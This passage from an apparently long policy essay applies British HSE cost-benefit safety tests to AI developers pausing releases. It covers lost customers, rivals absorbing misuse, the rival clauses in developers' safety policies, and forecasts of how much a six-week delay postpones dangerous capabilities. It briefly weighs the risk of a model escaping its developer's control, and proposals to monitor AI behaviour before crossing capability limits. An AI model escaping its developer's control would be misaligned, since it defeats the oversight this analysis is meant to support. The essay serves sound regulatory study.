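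Some medical benefits probably depend on general release. Millions of people can ask a public chatbot about their symptoms, and no developer could vet them all. A small clinic or university laboratory might not qualify for restricted access or know to apply. But most of these users could still use an older model during a pause.

Drug development depends less on general release because pharmaceutical companies are easy to identify and vet. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being essential to a drug that will save 1,000 lives a year, and that a six-week delay to the model delays the drug by six weeks. The expected loss is about six lives. If a regulator subtracted those lives from the benefit of the delay, the delay in the earlier worked example would have to prevent about 12 deaths instead of 6.3. If the regulator added them to the sacrifice instead, the delay would have to prevent only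 6.9. If the developer gave the drug company access during the pause, as Anthropic does for vetted life scientists with Mythos 5.2, the drug might not be delayed.

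## Whether ceded market position is a cost or a change in risk

When one developer pauses, its rivals can carry on. Developers often describe this as a single loss, "falling behind", but the phrase covers two claims. The commercial claim is that customers will go to a rival and never return, which would add to the developer's sacrifice. The safety claim is that a less careful company will take the lead, so the pause will remove less risk than it appears to.

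### Customers who never return

Suppose the developer in the earlier worked example delays its model by 42 days and loses £126 million in sales. Customers worth £0.5 million a day also switch to a rival and stay there for two years after the delay ends. Losing them costs the developer another £365 million, almost three times the sales lost during the delay. At £20 million per death avoided, the delay would have to prevent about 25 deaths instead of 6.3.

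HSE has no specific rule for ceded market position. Its rule on lost production seems to exclude the £365 million, because "only the lost production during the delay can be counted". But permanently losing a customer is a cost the firm can't recover, like the continuing losses from a slower machine, which HSE accepts. An inspector could answer that the slower machine's losses come from the measure itself, not from a competitor.

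HSE's checklist mentions market share only as something a firm might lose after a major accident, along with its reputation and share price. In that context, market share is a reason to spend more on safety. HSE doesn't require firms to consider these losses, but observes that they often affect decisions about investing in safer technology.

Pipeline operators treated it the same way in October 2004, when HSE asked them to comment on its draft guidance. UKOPA's *Comments of HSE Papers on CBA in support of ALARP Decisions* pointed out that lost business, market share and reputation "can be the dominant factor" in an analysis. This comment was about the benefits of preventing an accident, and UKOPA wanted HSE to be more specific about which benefits to include. One member of the group added that its company had looked closely at reputation and share price, and had completely revised its approach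 to risk as a result. The new approach was stricter for more serious potential accidents.

A developer that counts the customers it would lose by pausing should therefore also count those it might lose by releasing early. If an early release carried a 1% chance of an accident that cost the developer £20 billion in business, avoiding that risk would be worth £200 million, which would offset more than half of the £365 million.

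The developer would also need evidence that customers stay away. Some would have left anyway when a rival released something better, and some will come back for the developer's next model. Anthropic probably has useful records from its June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### When rivals have the same duty

HSE wants a level playing field, so it ignores whether a particular firm can afford a measure. A level playing field also limits how much market position a firm can lose. A factory that has to buy a machine guard doesn't lose market position to competitors that have to buy one too.

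A common duty to pause could preserve the order of AI developers even if they pause at different times. Suppose every developer has to spend 42 days on safeguards once its model reaches a certain level of hacking ability. The leader reaches that level on day 0 and resumes on day 42. A rival 20 days behind reaches it on day 20 and resumes on day 62. The rival catches up during the leader's pause, but it is 20 days behind again once both have finished.

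The leader would lose more of its lead under a common ceiling. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concludes that limiting perplexity would be good but not as good as other ways of slowing down, partly because developers could game the measure. The leader would have to stop at the ceiling, which would give its rivals time to catch up, so it could lose its whole lead. But its customers would have little reason to leave, since no rival could offer them a model above the ceiling either.

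Britain has neither kind of rule. If it imposed a duty only on developers based in Britain, they could lose customers permanently to American companies. Those losses would be real, but counting them as costs would, oddly, require less of British developers the more careless their foreign rivals were. A British manufacturer could likewise lose orders to competitors in countries that don't require machine guards, but HSE doesn't list such losses among the costs of a guard. Parliament could avoid most of the problem within Britain by applying the duty to every model sold there, although British developers might still lose customers abroad.

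### When a less careful rival takes the lead

Suppose a delay costs a developer £50 million and would prevent 10 deaths from misuse if nobody else had a similar model. But a rival is about to release one. People who would have misused the delayed model will use the rival's instead and cause seven of the 10 deaths anyway.

The delay still costs £50 million, but it now prevents only three deaths. The rival's release therefore counts on the risk side of the comparison, where it reduces the benefit of the delay. At £2 million per death prevented and a disproportion factor of 10, the developer's spending limit falls from £200 million to £60 million.

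A developer might also want to count the seven deaths as part of its sacrifice, on the grounds that they result from letting the rival get ahead. At £2 million each, they would add £14 million.

| Treatment of the seven deaths | Sacrifice | Spending limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | £50m | £200m | Delay required |
| Subtracted from the benefit | £50m | £60m | Delay required |
| Added to the sacrifice | £64m | £200m | Delay required |
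| Both subtracted and added | £64m | £60m | Developer may refuse |

In the last row, the developer counts the same seven deaths twice and so avoids a delay that the test requires. Adding them only to the sacrifice is also wrong, because they would then count for a tenth as much as the deaths that the delay prevents, as the patients did in the earlier example.

A developer can count lost customers as a cost and also reduce the estimated benefit of delaying or withholding the model because some misuse moves to other models. This isn't double counting, because the lost customers cost the developer money, while the displaced misuse harms other people. Putting a price on the displaced misuse and calling it a business loss would be a mistake.

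A delay could even increase the total risk. If the rival's safeguards were so poor that the people who switched to it caused 12 deaths instead of 10, the delay would lead to two extra deaths. HSE's rule for factory fumes would then exclude the delay however little it cost.

However, an inspector might refuse to consider the rival, just as HSE does not expect a railway to consider the passengers whom higher fares push into cars. Section 3 of the 1974 Act also concerns risks from the developer's own undertaking, and a factory could hardly defend polluting a river by saying that the factory upstream would pollute it anyway. On that reading, the delay is credited with preventing all 10 deaths. But an inspector could then demand an expensive delay that saved nobody, which is hard to reconcile with a test that weighs a measure against the risk it averts.

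If inspectors did accept the argument, it would be strongest for misuse, because an attacker needs only one capable model. It would be weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control. If two developers each have a 1% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is about 2%. A pause that removes one developer's risk roughly halves the total, even if the other carries on.

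The argument is also weaker when the developer uses the pause to improve its safeguards. A rival's release may cancel the benefit of keeping a dangerous model off the market for six weeks, but a better filter prevents harm for as long as people use the model.

Pausing can also slow rivals down. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and might steal American models and algorithms. If American models were less capable, Chinese companies would have less to copy. But the paper was arguing for regulating all American developers. A pause by one company would have a smaller effect, because Chinese rivals could copy another American company's model.

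### Clauses about rivals in developers' safety policies

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It then changed the policy because of the rival argument. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any of its existing protections.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

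The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". The plans and recommendations can differ greatly. For a model that could replace one of the world's few leading experts in designing biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, extended to more uses. For the industry, it recommends security good enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal or misuse the model.

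Competitors' actions can also require Anthropic to do more. Anthropic has committed to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them. According to GovAI, Anthropic will also match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and it can introduce them at a similar cost.

In *responsible scaling policy v3*, the person who led the drafting explained that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. They accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. The new policy does not forbid Anthropic from pausing alone, and Anthropic delayed its own pretraining less than five months after version 3.4 took effect.

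Anthropic's explanation combines several losses that fall into different categories under the reasonable practicability test. Anthropic warns that responsible developers would lose the ability "to do safety research and advance the public benefit". If less safety research makes future models more dangerous, that loss belongs on the risk side. The public benefit is a third-party benefit, which British regulators would exclude. Anthropic's new Risk Reports are meant to explain whether its models' benefits to the world justify their risks. Because such a report covers all these losses together, Anthropic would have to avoid counting any of them twice.

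OpenAI added a more specific clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own requirements, but only after confirming that the risk had really changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and judging that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This clause treats a rival's release as a change in risk, as the reasonable practicability test should. Google DeepMind included a broader reservation in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, noting that some protections do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that Google's own adoption might depend on what others did.

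### Whether a careful developer should stop alone

The blogger Scott Alexander argued against stopping alone in his post *Against SURA* (SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). His first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments. His second choice, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), is for the companies most concerned about safety to "work out a pause among themselves".

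That second plan depends on those companies having a lead. They would stay as far ahead as possible, pause together when AI was about to become dangerously powerful, and work on safety until less careful companies had almost caught up. A company with a six-month lead could spend up to six months on safety during that pause. If it stopped alone today, it would use up some of its lead before it knew what the most dangerous models were like.

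The argument assumes that the leading company is more careful, and every company can say that about itself. Vitalik (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Alexander's plan has the same structure as an openly nationalistic one, since both hold that we are the good side and so must build the dangerous thing first. He argues that in most conflicts both sides sincerely believe they are the good side, so people should prefer rules that would still work well if everyone followed them.

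The reasonable practicability test has the same problem when each developer applies it separately. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models, and misuse will kill 10 people if at least one is available. A pause costs each developer £50 million. Each can correctly say that pausing alone would prevent no deaths, so all three refuse. If all three paused, they would prevent 10 deaths at a cost of £150 million, which is below the £200 million limit. A regulator that assessed the pause for the whole industry would require it.

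This can happen even if all the developers are honest. Each takes the other two companies' decisions as fixed, but the regulator does not. Anthropic also thinks third-party oversight of all the relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees with Alexander that a global pause probably won't happen and that people need a fallback plan. But Mowshowitz expects reasonable forms of unilateral stopping to help that plan too, although the direction of the effect is uncertain. On this view, anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

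A lone pause can also be conditional. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) proposes that one company stop its capability research, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume the research if others do not follow. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. The option to resume limits how much market position the company can lose, and fits a test that the developer repeats every few months. The pause also gives the developer evidence about how its rivals respond, whereas the three developers in the example only assume how theirs would.

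Anthropic has its own reasons to expect some response from rivals. Amodei, its chief executive, says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that other companies then became much more interested in those practices. If a pause sometimes persuades a rival to be more careful, a developer that subtracts the harm its rivals will do from the benefit of pausing should also add the harm its example will prevent. The only evidence for this effect so far is Amodei's account, and a six-week pause is probably less likely to produce it than a less demanding practice.

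Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The argument about rivals also assumes that AI can be built safely, because a careful company's lead does little for safety if the company can't make its own model safe.

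Lifland disagrees with Amodei about the order of events. He thinks pausing AI research as soon as possible would buy time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, American developers could resume research, moving as slowly as they could without losing to China. He also thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a pause by the United States alone could not be long enough.

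### How much lead Anthropic's delay gave up

In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so six weeks could be a large part of Anthropic's lead.

Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which makes the delay's effect look much smaller. His group, the AI Futures Project, produced the estimate with a computer model of AI progress. The model tracks effective compute, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. Tripling both gives nine times the effective compute.

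In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) first estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach an "Automated Coder", the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They describe three ways to set this amount, based on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up their engineers.

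They prefer the last method, which subtracts 1 from the speed-up, estimates how quickly the remainder doubles, and projects it forward. If AI makes engineers twice as fast today, the remainder is 1, so they are three times as fast after one doubling and five times as fast after two. The model also forecasts later milestones, such as the automation of AI research, and can estimate how much a policy would postpone them. The results vary widely, so the group reports the median.

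The estimate for Anthropic's delay is small because research continues while pretraining waits. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to study a different measure, a period in which a company may not use a new AI model for its own AI research. It finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. These delays are still fairly short, it explains, because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The delays are longer than the waiting periods, presumably because the company has to wait again for each new AI model.

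Lifland thinks two to three days is slightly too low for the pretraining delay. The forecast also depends on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' (2026) *Q3.5 Timelines Update* predicted that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. If that is wrong, a six-week delay could have a different effect.

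The figure is not evidence for the rival argument, because Lifland doesn't attribute the small effect to rivals overtaking Anthropic. If anything, the figure suggests that Anthropic has given up little of its technical lead. Anthropic could still launch its next model several weeks late and lose customers, even if it reached dangerous capabilities only a few days later than it otherwise would have.

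A developer in Anthropic's position should therefore not claim both that it has lost six weeks of its lead and that the delay postpones danger by only two days, unless it can explain why the two figures differ. The estimate of how long the delay postpones danger also does not measure the whole safety benefit, because Anthropic's security and alignment work during the delay could reduce risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the original date. An inspector would need a separate estimate of how much safer that work had made the model.
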